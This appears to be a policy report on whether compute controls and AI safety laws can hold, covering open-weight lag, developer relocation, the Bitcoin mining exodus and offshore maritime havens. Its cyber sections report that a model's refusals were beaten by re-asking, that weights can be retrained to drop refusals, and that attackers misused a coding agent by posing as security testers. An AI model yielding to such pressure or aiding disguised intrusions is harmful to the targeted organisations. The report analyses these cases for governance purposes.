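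AI compute may stay concentrated in the United States even as other states acquire large amounts of it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 the United States will own nearly 70 percent of the world's AI compute, much as it does today, while China will own about 15 percent, Europe 5 percent and the rest of the world 11 percent. But the total is growing so fast that Europe's 5 percent would come to about 21 gigawatts, more than the combined 15.7 gigawatts of the 99 large sites Epoch AI tracks now.

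### The same capability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less computation. They improve the model's structure, the order and quality of its training data, and the refinement after the main training run. Researchers variously estimate that the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 3, 6 or 16 each year.

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is 5 × 10²⁶ / rᵗ. It reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, a 50-fold drop, when rᵗ = 50, so t = ln 50 / ln r.

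| Yearly reduction | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.6 years |
| 6-fold | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.2 years |
| 16-fold | 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.4 years |

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1,000 H100-equivalents about six months. Buying those chips would cost around $31 million at the Malaysian price, and renting them would cost less. Some middle-income countries could already afford to train their own models. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a usable model, well short of the frontier, for $8 million to $14 million on H100 chips.

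Estimates of r differ mainly because researchers measure different things. They can measure how much compute a model needs to predict text with a given accuracy, or to reach a given score on mathematics and programming tests. The second approach includes gains from refinement after the main training run, which can raise test scores a great deal while barely affecting text prediction. Researchers also have to decide whether better data counts as progress. Stanford HAI's report gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer weights than xAI's Grok 4. It matches Grok 4 on several tests because its developers selected and cleaned the training data carefully.

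Whether the capability is new also matters. A developer that is catching up knows the goal is possible, can read how others reached it, and may be able to train on a stronger model's answers. Its compute needs can therefore fall faster than those of the leaders, who have to find the method. However, small models sometimes match large ones on familiar tests but do worse on unfamiliar work, in which case a high value of r partly reflects how well developers have prepared for the tests. A cautious regulator should plan for the faster rates without assuming that every capability follows them. No good public measurements of r exist for the capabilities that matter most here, such as helping to design a weapon or evading human control.

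### How far open-weight models lag

A state doesn't have to train a model if someone publishes one with the capability it wants. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap, measured on an index that combines many tests, had widened slightly since October 2025. Four months corresponds to about 8 points on the index, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

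For cyberattacks, the best evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by five months.

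AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind closed models in AISI's tests, so the gap had narrowed. The simulated network had no defenders, so these results are a poor guide to attacks on well-protected targets.

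The lag may have grown again since. AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models released in April 2026 that had made unusually large advances. In July, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the victim's computer, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. But it completed the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight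 models* put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind on cyber capabilities.

All these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public tests with results on tests whose questions are private, and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although open-weight models may do badly on private tests partly because outside hosting companies run them poorly. Another weakness, according to the newsletter Interconnects, is that most comparisons use a simple standard set-up, whereas developers train their models to work with more elaborate tools. Even if the true lag is twice Epoch AI's figure of four months, it is only eight months.

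Defenders have these months to repair their systems before anyone can download a comparable attack tool. Safeguards don't extend that time by much. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI asked again until it complied. Users who have the weights can also retrain a model to stop refusing.

A short lag doesn't mean that anyone could have built these models. The companies that built them have large computing clusters and expert staff, and the leading companies are Chinese. If Beijing told Moonshot, DeepSeek and a few others to stop publishing their weights, a country without its own developer might have to wait for better algorithms, which, based on the figures above, takes years instead of months.

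### Copied answers, stolen weights and rented models

Distillation means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. It requires only access to the stronger model and saves much of the trial and error that went into building it. But the new model learns only what the answers contain. If a closed model refuses to write attack code, its answers will include few examples to copy. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models at exploiting browser flaws.

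Anyone who stole a trained model would gain all its capabilities at once. Kurosaki (2026) notes in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* that thieves can remove the safeguards and that the original model keeps working normally, so the owner may not notice the theft. The compute needed to train the model would no longer be a barrier, because the thief would not have to train it.

Some attackers don't need to build, copy or steal a model. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent for espionage. The attackers disguised their requests as defensive security tests. By Woodward and Rogoyski's account, the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Controlling who can build frontier models would not have stopped the attackers, because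 they were using an American one. But Anthropic could see what they were doing and shut them out, which a developer can't do once it has published a model's weights and others run it themselves.

### Splitting a run between sites

In ordinary training, all the chips work on one version of the model and exchange corrections after every step. For a model with a trillion weights and two bytes per correction, each exchange is 2 terabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send between two data centres over a line that carries 100 gigabits a second. If a training step takes 10 seconds, the chips would be idle nearly all the time, which is one reason developers put so many of them in one place.

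Alternatively, each site can train its own copy for a while and then average its results with those of the others. If the sites do this only every 500 steps, they wait 160 seconds after some 80 minutes of work, losing about 3 percent of their time. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same amount of compute. Researchers have trained fairly small models this way over the internet, but how well the method works for a frontier model is not publicly known.

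A developer that splits a run across fifty places, with 1,000 chips in each, still has to get all 50,000. But splitting weakens any rule that applies only to large data centres, and it means that no single country has to host the whole run. A determined developer might not need to split the run to avoid notice. At the Malaysian site's efficiency, 50,000 H100-equivalents draw about 40 megawatts. Epoch AI generally tracks American sites only from about 100 megawatts and finds smaller ones hard to spot.

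### One copy or a hundred thousand

Once a model exists, running a single copy is cheap. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fit in the memory of 35 H100 chips, which would cost about $1 million at the Malaysian site's price per unit. Most users would rent chips instead. According to AISI, one attempt at its 32-step network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model did not get as far.

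The cost of running a model rises with the amount of work it does, because it has to repeat its calculations for every word it produces. At AISI's price for GLM-5.2, 100,000 attempts at the network attack would cost $4.6 million, which a state or a large criminal group could afford. But 100,000 agents that each did that much work every day would cost about $1.7 billion a year. A country hoping to replace its researchers with AI, or to run a permanent cyber force of that size, would need access to very large data centres even if the weights were free.

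These costs will fall too. World capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Demand seems to be growing even faster, so for now anyone who wants to run a model on a huge scale has to compete with the world's richest companies for scarce chips.

### How long could control over compute last?

Governments currently have an unusual opportunity to control frontier AI. A handful of companies own most of the compute, one company makes nearly all the best chips, and the largest data centers are too big to hide. If the United States and China agreed to stop training runs above a certain size, no other state could soon carry one out against their wishes.

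Such a limit would become ineffective if governments never lowered it. To keep a capability that now takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP out of reach, they would have to lower the limit within two years to 5.6 × 10²⁵ at the slowest of the three rates of progress, and to 2 × 10²⁴ at the fastest. Each reduction would apply the limit to more universities and small companies whose work is harmless. Eventually there would be too many places to inspect, and open-weight releases could make the limit ineffective long before then.

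How much this matters depends on the danger. If the worst risk is losing control of a system more capable than any before it, the first such system will probably be built in one of the few places with the most compute, and a limit there could prevent or delay it. For cyberattacks, an older model may be enough, so a limit on new training runs mostly gives defenders more time. That time has some value because the AI-run attacks seen so far have relied on weaknesses that defenders know how to fix, such as unpatched software and default passwords.

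Delay would not be enough if there is no defence against the danger. Barrett observed that small groups of countries cooperate more easily, which is a reason to reach an agreement early, while two states hold most of the compute. Any country with a thousand good chips and the people to use them could, by the arithmetic above, be able to produce within about one to four years a capability that only those two states and a few others can produce today.

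## Do developers move to escape regulation?

Since few countries have a frontier developer of their own, most havens would have to attract one from abroad. AI companies often warn that strict rules will make them leave. So far they have withheld a number of products from Europe and made a few moves, but most of the moves had little to do with safety rules.

### Threats to leave

In May 2023, while the EU was still drafting its AI Act, Sam Altman said, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating" (Time magazine, quoted in Quartz). Two days later, Reuters' *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe* (2023) described him as "reversing a threat". The act came into force in August 2024, and OpenAI still sells its products in the EU. Altman was talking about withdrawing a service rather than moving development, which OpenAI already did in the United States. He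 may also have been bargaining, since DW (2023) quotes him as saying that the draft would overregulate but that he had heard it would "get pulled back".

OpenAI's remark to the British government about "strategic decisions on where to train models" concerned copyright. In a summary of its submission, OpenAI said that other countries were competing for AI investment and talent, and asked for a broad exception that would let developers analyse protected works without permission. Onward, a think tank that favours such a reform, claims that British copyright law already leads developers to train in the United States, Japan and Singapore, and notes that no prominent language model was trained in Britain. But most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, and OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so they would probably have trained there regardless of British law.

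Onward's better example is Stability AI, a London company that says it does all its training abroad. Whatever the reason for that choice, it helped the company in court. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the use of its photographs, but in 2025 Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any of the training had happened in Britain.

OpenAI has also talked about leaving California. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reports that they considered moving if the state obstructed their plan to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company. $19 billion of funding depended on the conversion. A spokesperson said there were no concrete plans to leave. Corporate and charity law and investors' demands prompted the discussions.

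The state dropped its objections in October 2025, and Attorney General Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he had secured "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". The agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) is weaker, because it commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state only as far as this is compatible with its directors' legal duties and its mission. It requires 21 days' written notice before a move, and it doesn't cover where OpenAI trains its models.

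A threat to leave can succeed even if no developer moves. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a proposed California AI safety law, would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* attributes the veto to the bill's far-reaching provisions.

### Products kept out of Europe

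Companies have been quicker to withhold products than to move. The table lists four well-known cases.

| Product | What happened | Law behind it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks in 2023, then returned with new privacy notices and age checks | Privacy |
| Google's chatbot Bard | Google opened it to 180 countries in May 2023 but to the EU only in July | Privacy |
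| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Apple launched it in the United States in October 2024 and in the EU in April 2025 | Competition |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | From 2024, Meta's licences excluded people and companies based in the EU | Privacy, according to Meta |

None of these cases involved a law on catastrophic risk. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2025, after all four cases. Three of the products also reached Europeans within months, once the companies had changed them or satisfied the regulator.

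Withholding a product from Europe can protect Europeans from the harm that comes from using it, such as the misuse of their personal data, but a test that goes wrong elsewhere could still harm them. Meta's licence denied Europeans the legal right to use the image models, but the files were still on the internet.

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* that Austria urged the EU to explore hosting the company. According to The Telegraph India's *Austria calls on European Union to host Anthropic amid US restrictions*, the Austrian state secretary Alexander Proell offered legal certainty, capital and market access, but did not explain how the company could move. Proell was trying to attract a frontier developer to a place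 with stricter AI rules than the United States, because he feared that Europe would lose access to the technology.

### Companies that did move

Manus, a company founded in China that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 and laid off most of its staff in China. The American investment firm Benchmark had recently led a $75 million investment in it, and the US Treasury had asked whether the deal broke new limits on American investment in Chinese AI. Manus also relied on Claude models, which Anthropic does not offer in China. Investors, access to foreign technology and the rivalry between the US and China explain the move better than any safety rule does. Manus still faced Chinese scrutiny after it moved. China's commerce ministry opened a review within weeks of Meta agreeing to buy the company in December 2025.

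Other Chinese developers have moved only their training runs. The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 4.8 petabytes of data on hard drives in their suitcases, to train a model on rented Nvidia chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres. They went there for chips that American export controls kept out of China. The researchers and headquarters stayed in China and remained subject to its rules on generative AI.

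This is the clearest evidence that companies can move frontier-scale work abroad to get around a government's restriction. The American rule threatened to leave these companies without competitive hardware, so they had far more to gain from going abroad than a developer that only has to write safety reports.

Fox Business' *AI giant Palantir moves its headquarters to Florida as tech company exodus* covers the data-analysis software company's move from Denver to the Miami area, announced in February 2026. Palantir's brief announcement did not mention the broad AI law that Colorado had passed in 2024, though the move could easily be mistaken for an escape from regulation. When the company left Silicon Valley for Denver in 2020, its chief executive had complained about Silicon Valley's values. Palantir had about 600 of its 4,429 employees in Denver and did not say how many would move. Fox Business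 also mentions billionaires leaving California, but over a proposed wealth tax.

At least one AI company has moved to a country with stricter rules. Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026) reports that Langdock moved its legal headquarters to Germany because it wants to become a "European hyperscaler", a very large cloud provider. Langdock doesn't develop frontier models, but the millions it spent suggest that even changing a company's legal seat can cost much more than the paperwork.

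### After the new safety laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their common subjects as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. By the end of October 2026, no frontier developer had publicly moved its headquarters, research staff or training runs to escape these laws or the EU's AI Act.

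xAI comes closest to being an exception. It became part of SpaceX, which is based in Texas, in February 2026. But Elon Musk announced that SpaceX would leave California in July 2024, more than a year before the state passed its AI law, and he blamed a law about gender identity in schools.

Two developers have asked California for more regulation. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, the 2025 safety law, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In October, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). Companies planning to leave would have little reason to make such requests, although they may prefer a law they helped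 write.

Developers have stayed under rules that require little of them, which is almost no evidence of how they would respond to a ban on large training runs. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and follow their own safety plans, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027.

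Companies also have cheaper ways to avoid a law than moving. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists ways to comply with the wording of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. A company could describe commercial work as research, or release a model under an open-source licence that gives outsiders little of use. It could also train its models abroad, because it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training outside the EU. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the act by June 2025, but most of its duties had not yet taken effect.

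By some estimates, compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. A frontier developer would hardly notice €400,000. But 17 percent of a $1.5 billion project would be $255 million, enough to make a company think about moving. The percentage probably exaggerates the burden on such a project, since legal work and documentation don't grow in proportion to the number of chips.

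### What Bitcoin miners did after China's ban

Bitcoin miners have faced much harsher regulation. They use specialised computers to compete to add records to the Bitcoin ledger and earn new coins. In spring and summer 2021, when China had more miners than any other country, its authorities closed mines nationwide.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated each country's share of the world's mining power to see where the miners had gone. It used location data from several mining pools, groups of miners that combine their computing power and share the proceeds. These pools accounted for roughly a third of the world's mining power.

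| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46.0% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

China's share was already falling before the ban, so the ban did not cause all of the shift. But the network's total computing power roughly halved between May and July 2021 and recovered by the end of the year, which fits a sudden shutdown followed by relocation.

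The zero for August is almost certainly wrong. The location data came from internet addresses, which miners can disguise by sending their traffic through another country. The Cambridge researchers thought that many Chinese miners had kept working behind foreign addresses. Once the miners felt safer, they stopped doing so, and China reappeared in the data with about a fifth of the world's mining. The Chinese government had pushed much of the industry abroad, but some of it had continued underground despite the state's powers of surveillance.

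Kazakhstan attracted miners with cheap coal power, then cut their electricity during shortages in the winter of 2021–22. The United States gained the largest share, partly because it offered electricity, capital and reasonably secure property rights. Miners fleeing a ban therefore did not simply choose the country with the fewest laws.

Bitcoin mining is unusually easy to move. A miner can put the machines in a shipping container and restart them wherever there is electricity and an ordinary internet connection. Mining also needs few employees and no local customers. Frontier training requires many more people and much faster connections between chips. The Bitcoin case is therefore a better guide to what small groups running open-weight models might do than to what OpenAI or Google would probably do.

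### Do polluting factories move?

Economists have studied the pollution haven hypothesis for decades, the idea that polluting industries move to countries with weak environmental rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a 2017 review of this research, in which Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

Regulation can have a small but real effect on where companies invest. American clean-air law is stricter in counties that fail national air-quality standards. In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, Hanna (2010) followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and compared those with more plants under the stricter rules to those with fewer. The rules caused the regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. The companies did not shift their investment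 disproportionately to developing countries, although the simplest version of the hypothesis predicts that they would.

*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) gives one reason the effects are usually small. Pollution control made up a small share of total costs for most American industries. The industries with the highest pollution-control costs also tended to be the hardest to move, because they depended on heavy plants or on being close to their markets.

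A costly rule can, however, push an activity abroad when the activity can move easily. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air, which mainly affected plants that recycle car batteries. The rule made the air cleaner near those plants but moved part of the harm to Mexico. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2022) found that exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly and production at Mexican recycling plants increased. The health of newborn babies worsened within two miles of the Mexican plants compared with areas slightly farther away.

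Hanna's results also suggest that a count of departing headquarters could miss much of the movement. A company can keep its main office and staff in place and build its next plant abroad. For AI, the equivalent would be a gradual shift in where developers open laboratories and rent new data centres. OpenAI's use of the Abu Dhabi site could be part of such a shift, though cheap energy, Emirati money and American foreign policy are enough to explain it.

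### What keeps a frontier developer in place

OpenAI's agreement with California acknowledges that the company grew "in large part because California is its home", and mentions access to talent. Researchers who dislike a move can join a nearby competitor, and most agreements not to work for a rival are unenforceable in California. A developer that moved its laboratory to a small regulatory haven could therefore lose many of the researchers who make the laboratory valuable to its host.

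An AI company that rents its compute can move its offices out of a state without moving the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and large American training sites are already far from the companies' Californian offices. The Stanford Review argues that sunk investment in immovable infrastructure prevents AI companies from leaving a state, but that applies to whoever owns the buildings.

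Leaving the United States altogether would be much harder. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and the government can stop exports of the best chips. It can also restrict foreign access to a finished model, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. It might not let a developer take its weights abroad, and a developer that tried would risk losing American customers and government work, such as the contracts worth up to $200 million each that the Defense Department gave to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025.

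These ties depend on circumstances that could change. If training a dangerous model came to cost $30 million instead of more than a billion, a developer would no longer need the largest American investors and cloud companies. If AI systems did most of the research, the developer would need fewer researchers, and a smaller group would be easier to move. Chinese chips that matched Nvidia's would weaken American control over hardware. A ban on a developer's main work would also give it a reason to accept losses that it would not accept to avoid a reporting duty.

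### What havens can offer

Governments that want AI companies can create special zones with their own rules. Abu Dhabi's financial free zone applies English common law to commercial disputes, although UAE criminal law still applies there. Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, went further and let companies choose among several countries' regulations or propose their own. It attracted clinics offering experimental gene therapies. But Honduras repealed the law behind the zone in 2022, its Supreme Court declared such zones unconstitutional in 2024, and Próspera's owners are seeking nearly $11 billion in compensation. A company considering a large data centre in such a zone would have to judge how long the rules would last after a change of government.

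A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, that operates under the law of another country. Estonia keeps backups of important government records in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would extend the idea to commercial customers, so that a foreign company could use computers in Saudi Arabia under the law of a third country.

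Such an arrangement need not weaken regulation. If American law applied to an American developer's computers in Saudi Arabia, the developer would gain electricity and space without escaping American regulation. The danger would come from a guest state with weak rules, because the host would have given up its right to inspect the computers and the guest might have no inspectors.

Cheap electricity matters less to AI companies than to Bitcoin miners, for whom it is the main running cost. A cluster of 50,000 H100-equivalents drawing 40 megawatts uses about 350,000 megawatt-hours a year. Cutting the price from $80 to $40 per megawatt-hour would save $14 million a year, but the cluster itself costs $1.5 billion, or about $300 million a year over five years. A quick connection to the grid is probably worth more than a discount, since chips lose value while idle. Countries with strict laws can also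 offer quick connections. Britain promises them for its AI Growth Zones, along with cheaper electricity for zones in some regions.

A haven for AI developers needs advanced chips, and for now the United States sets conditions on the export of the best ones. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, after the United States raised concerns that they were reaching China. A government that depends on importing these chips would find it hard to shelter a developer that the United States wanted to stop, though it could more easily shelter one that the United States did not object to.

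## Which law applies at sea, in orbit or on a self-declared territory?

A haven on land has a government that other governments can pressure. A developer could try to avoid having a host government by putting its computers on a ship in international waters, on a satellite, or on a platform that its owners declare to be a new country. At least one state still has authority over nearly everything that happens in these places, but that state may have little interest in using it.

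### From port to the high seas

A company could register a ship in Panama, load it with AI chips in Rotterdam and train a model on board as it sails into the Atlantic. The ship's distance from the coast would determine which governments could intervene. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) divides the sea into zones, and a coastal state has less power over foreign ships the farther they are from its shore. The United States has never ratified the convention, but it accepts most of these rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

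Dutch law applies in full in Dutch ports, so officials can inspect a ship there or stop it from leaving. The Netherlands can also set conditions for entering its ports, which is useful because every ship eventually needs a port.

A state's territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from its coast. The state is sovereign there too, but it must let foreign ships through if their passage is quick, continuous and "innocent", meaning it doesn't harm the state's peace, good order or security. The United Nations convention lists activities that make passage harmful, including fishing, research and "any other activity not having a direct bearing on passage". Training an AI model has no bearing on passage, so the Netherlands would have an argument for stopping the ship. Other governments might object that the same reading would bar cruise ships from running their casinos. The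 Netherlands could not demand special safeguards on a passing ship's chips, because a coastal state may only hold foreign ships' equipment to generally accepted international standards, and none exist for AI.

A country's exclusive economic zone reaches up to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) from its coast. Foreign ships can sail freely there, but the coastal state controls fishing, minerals and energy from wind and water. It also has the exclusive right to authorise artificial islands and economic installations, and its safety laws apply on them. A data centre on a fixed platform 60 miles off the Dutch coast would therefore be under Dutch law.

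A ship that anchors in the zone for months is harder to classify. The coastal state could argue that it has become an installation, and the owner that it is still a ship. Russia, for example, lists its floating nuclear power station at the Arctic port of Pevek as a ship, although the reactors don't propel it. Where the convention doesn't settle who has authority, the states concerned should resolve the conflict fairly and "in the light of all the relevant circumstances", which makes the outcome hard for a company to predict.

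The high seas lie beyond the zone, and no state may claim sovereignty over them. Each ship there is under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, the state where it is registered. So only Panama may normally stop the company's ship in the middle of the Atlantic.

States may also build artificial islands on the high seas. If an island stands on a continental shelf that extends past 200 nautical miles, the coastal state has the same authority over it as it would in its economic zone. For islands elsewhere on the high seas, the maritime lawyer Louis McDonough Monroy infers from the convention's pollution rules that the state that sets up the island has authority over it. He finds no provision for an island that no state controls.

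| Zone | Data-centre ship with a foreign flag | Fixed platform |
|---|---|---|
| Port | Coastal state has full authority | Coastal state has full authority |
| Territorial sea, to 12 nautical miles | Coastal state is sovereign but must allow innocent passage | Coastal state has full authority |
| Exclusive economic zone, to 200 nautical miles | Mostly the flag state; unclear if the ship stays in one place | Coastal state has exclusive authority |
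| High seas | Flag state, with a few exceptions | Coastal state on its own continental shelf; otherwise probably the state that sets it up |

### When the flag state does not care

Shipowners can choose their flag state. Many choose a flag of convenience, which means registering in a state that accepts foreign owners for a fee and often imposes few requirements on them. Panama and Liberia, Nussbaum's models for an AI haven, run two of the largest registers of this kind. The convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define one, and each state sets its own conditions for registration. In a 1999 case about the tanker *Saiga*, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea decided that other states can't refuse to recognise a ship's nationality just because the link is weak.

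In return, flag states must keep a register, have their ships surveyed and control "administrative, technical and social matters" on board. These duties mainly concern seaworthiness, crews and pollution, and do not clearly oblige a flag state such as Panama to check whether an AI model is safe. Even the established duties are hard to enforce, according to the legal handbook *Ship Registration*. A government that thinks a flag state has lost control of a ship can report the facts to that state, which must then investigate but decides for itself what action is appropriate.

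Under Article 110, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect one of five things:

- piracy
- slave trading
- unauthorised broadcasting, if the warship's state has jurisdiction over it
- that the ship has no nationality
- that the ship really has the same nationality as the warship

Dangerous AI development isn't on this list. Drug smuggling isn't either, so states depend on the flag state's cooperation to act against it. Government ships on non-commercial service have complete immunity from other states' jurisdiction, so no foreign navy could lawfully board a data-centre ship that a government ran for its own research.

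If Panama refused to act against the company's ship, other governments could wait for it to enter one of their ports. They could also press Panama to allow a boarding or to strike the ship off its register. The United Nations convention allows a warship to board a stateless ship, one without a flag, to check its papers and to search it if doubts remain. But it explicitly allows arrest and seizure only for piracy and unauthorised broadcasting. Governments disagree about whether they may arrest a stateless ship's crew when the case has no other connection to their country, so McDonough Monroy's argument that every state could enforce its own laws on such a ship may go too far.

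### Del Complex and its barge

In autumn 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they were training powerful AI models. The same week, an organisation called Del Complex announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster, a solar-powered barge that would carry 10,000 H100 chips and armed guards and have the status of a "sovereign nation state". Its post on X had more than 2.2 million views. TechRadar's *The first AI nation?* reported the plan as genuine, and McDonough Monroy treated it as genuine in his legal analysis.

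Del Complex's AI barge was almost certainly an art project. Vice's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge* noted that Del Complex called itself an "alternate reality corporation", sold digital collectibles and clothing, and used apparently AI-generated pictures on its website. Techopedia traced the images of the barge to photographs of the Estrella del Mar III, a floating power plant that Siemens Energy built for Santo Domingo. When Vice contacted Sterling Crispin, an artist and software developer who called himself a researcher at Del Complex, he answered only in character.

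Crispin later denied being satirical and described Del Complex as "a legally recognized corporation", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Solar powered AI barges loaded with GPUs proposed to bypass AI regulations*. Del Complex may be a registered company, but anyone can register one, and no evidence has emerged that a barge existed.

Solar power could not have run the barge. With cooling and networking, 10,000 H100 chips draw about 14 megawatts. Solar panels average roughly 40 watts per square metre over day and night, so the barge would have needed 350,000 square metres of panels, about the area of 50 football pitches. Data Center Dynamics put the demand at 100 megawatts, apparently because it counted 10,000 eight-chip servers instead of 10,000 chips. Del Complex later added gas turbines to the design, which would have required regular fuel deliveries.

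Del Complex also claimed that each barge would meet the four criteria for statehood in the Montevideo Convention of 1933: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. The population would consist of staff and guards, but people who live on board only while they work there are a workforce rather than a permanent population. The barge would be the territory, although no state can acquire any part of the high seas and even an artificial island lacks the legal status of a natural one. The proposed government was a charter that the operators and their corporate partners could amend. This criterion would be the easiest to meet, because a company can organise life on a barge. Relations with other states depend on those states' willingness, and McDonough Monroy finds them very reluctant to recognise claims of sovereignty on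 the high seas.

### Sealand and HavenCo

The best-known self-declared territory is Sealand, a fort that Britain built in the North Sea during the Second World War, about seven miles off the Suffolk coast. British territorial waters then extended only three nautical miles, so the fort was outside them. Roy Bates, a former army major who had run a radio station from another fort, occupied it and proclaimed a principality in September 1967.

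In 1968, after Bates's son had fired warning shots near a boat, an English court decided that it had no jurisdiction because Sealand, the fort that Bates had declared independent, was outside territorial waters. The court had decided only how far British law reached, but Bates treated the decision as recognition of Sealand's independence. A court in Cologne considered statehood in 1978, when a German man claimed to have become a citizen of Sealand. It rejected the claim because a man-made platform is not territory and the few people on it did not form the kind of community that a state needs. No state has recognised Sealand. In 1987 Britain extended its territorial sea to 12 nautical miles, which put the fort inside it.

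In 2000 a start-up called HavenCo began hosting data on the fort for customers who wanted to keep it away from other countries' courts. HavenCo banned child pornography, spam and hacking but would host almost anything else. It depended on the mainland for fuel, equipment and staff. It also relied on wireless links, because it never got the fast cable connection it had planned.

HavenCo attracted few customers. Many were online casinos, which could find cheaper and more reliable hosting in ordinary countries with tolerant gambling laws. Ryan Lackey, one of its founders, left in 2002 after a dispute with the Bates family, who took over the business. The founders had wanted to be beyond the reach of courts, so they had no neutral court to settle the dispute. HavenCo's service went offline in 2008, though no government had boarded the fort.

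### How governments stopped pirate radio

Governments tried to stop the offshore radio stations of the 1960s. Terramedia's *Broadcasting laws* dates the boom in Britain from March 28, 1964, when Radio Caroline began broadcasting pop music from a ship. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Shutting down pop stations*, more than a dozen ships were soon broadcasting from just beyond the three-mile limit. They made their money from advertising and were very popular.

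The preamble to the Council of Europe's *European Agreement for the Prevention of Broadcasts transmitted from Stations outside National Territories* (1965) notes that international radio regulations already prohibited broadcasting stations on ships outside national territory. To enforce the prohibition from land, the agreement's members undertook to punish anyone under their jurisdiction who supplied a station with equipment, repairs, provisions or transport, produced material for it, or arranged its advertising. These rules applied to members' own citizens even outside national territory.

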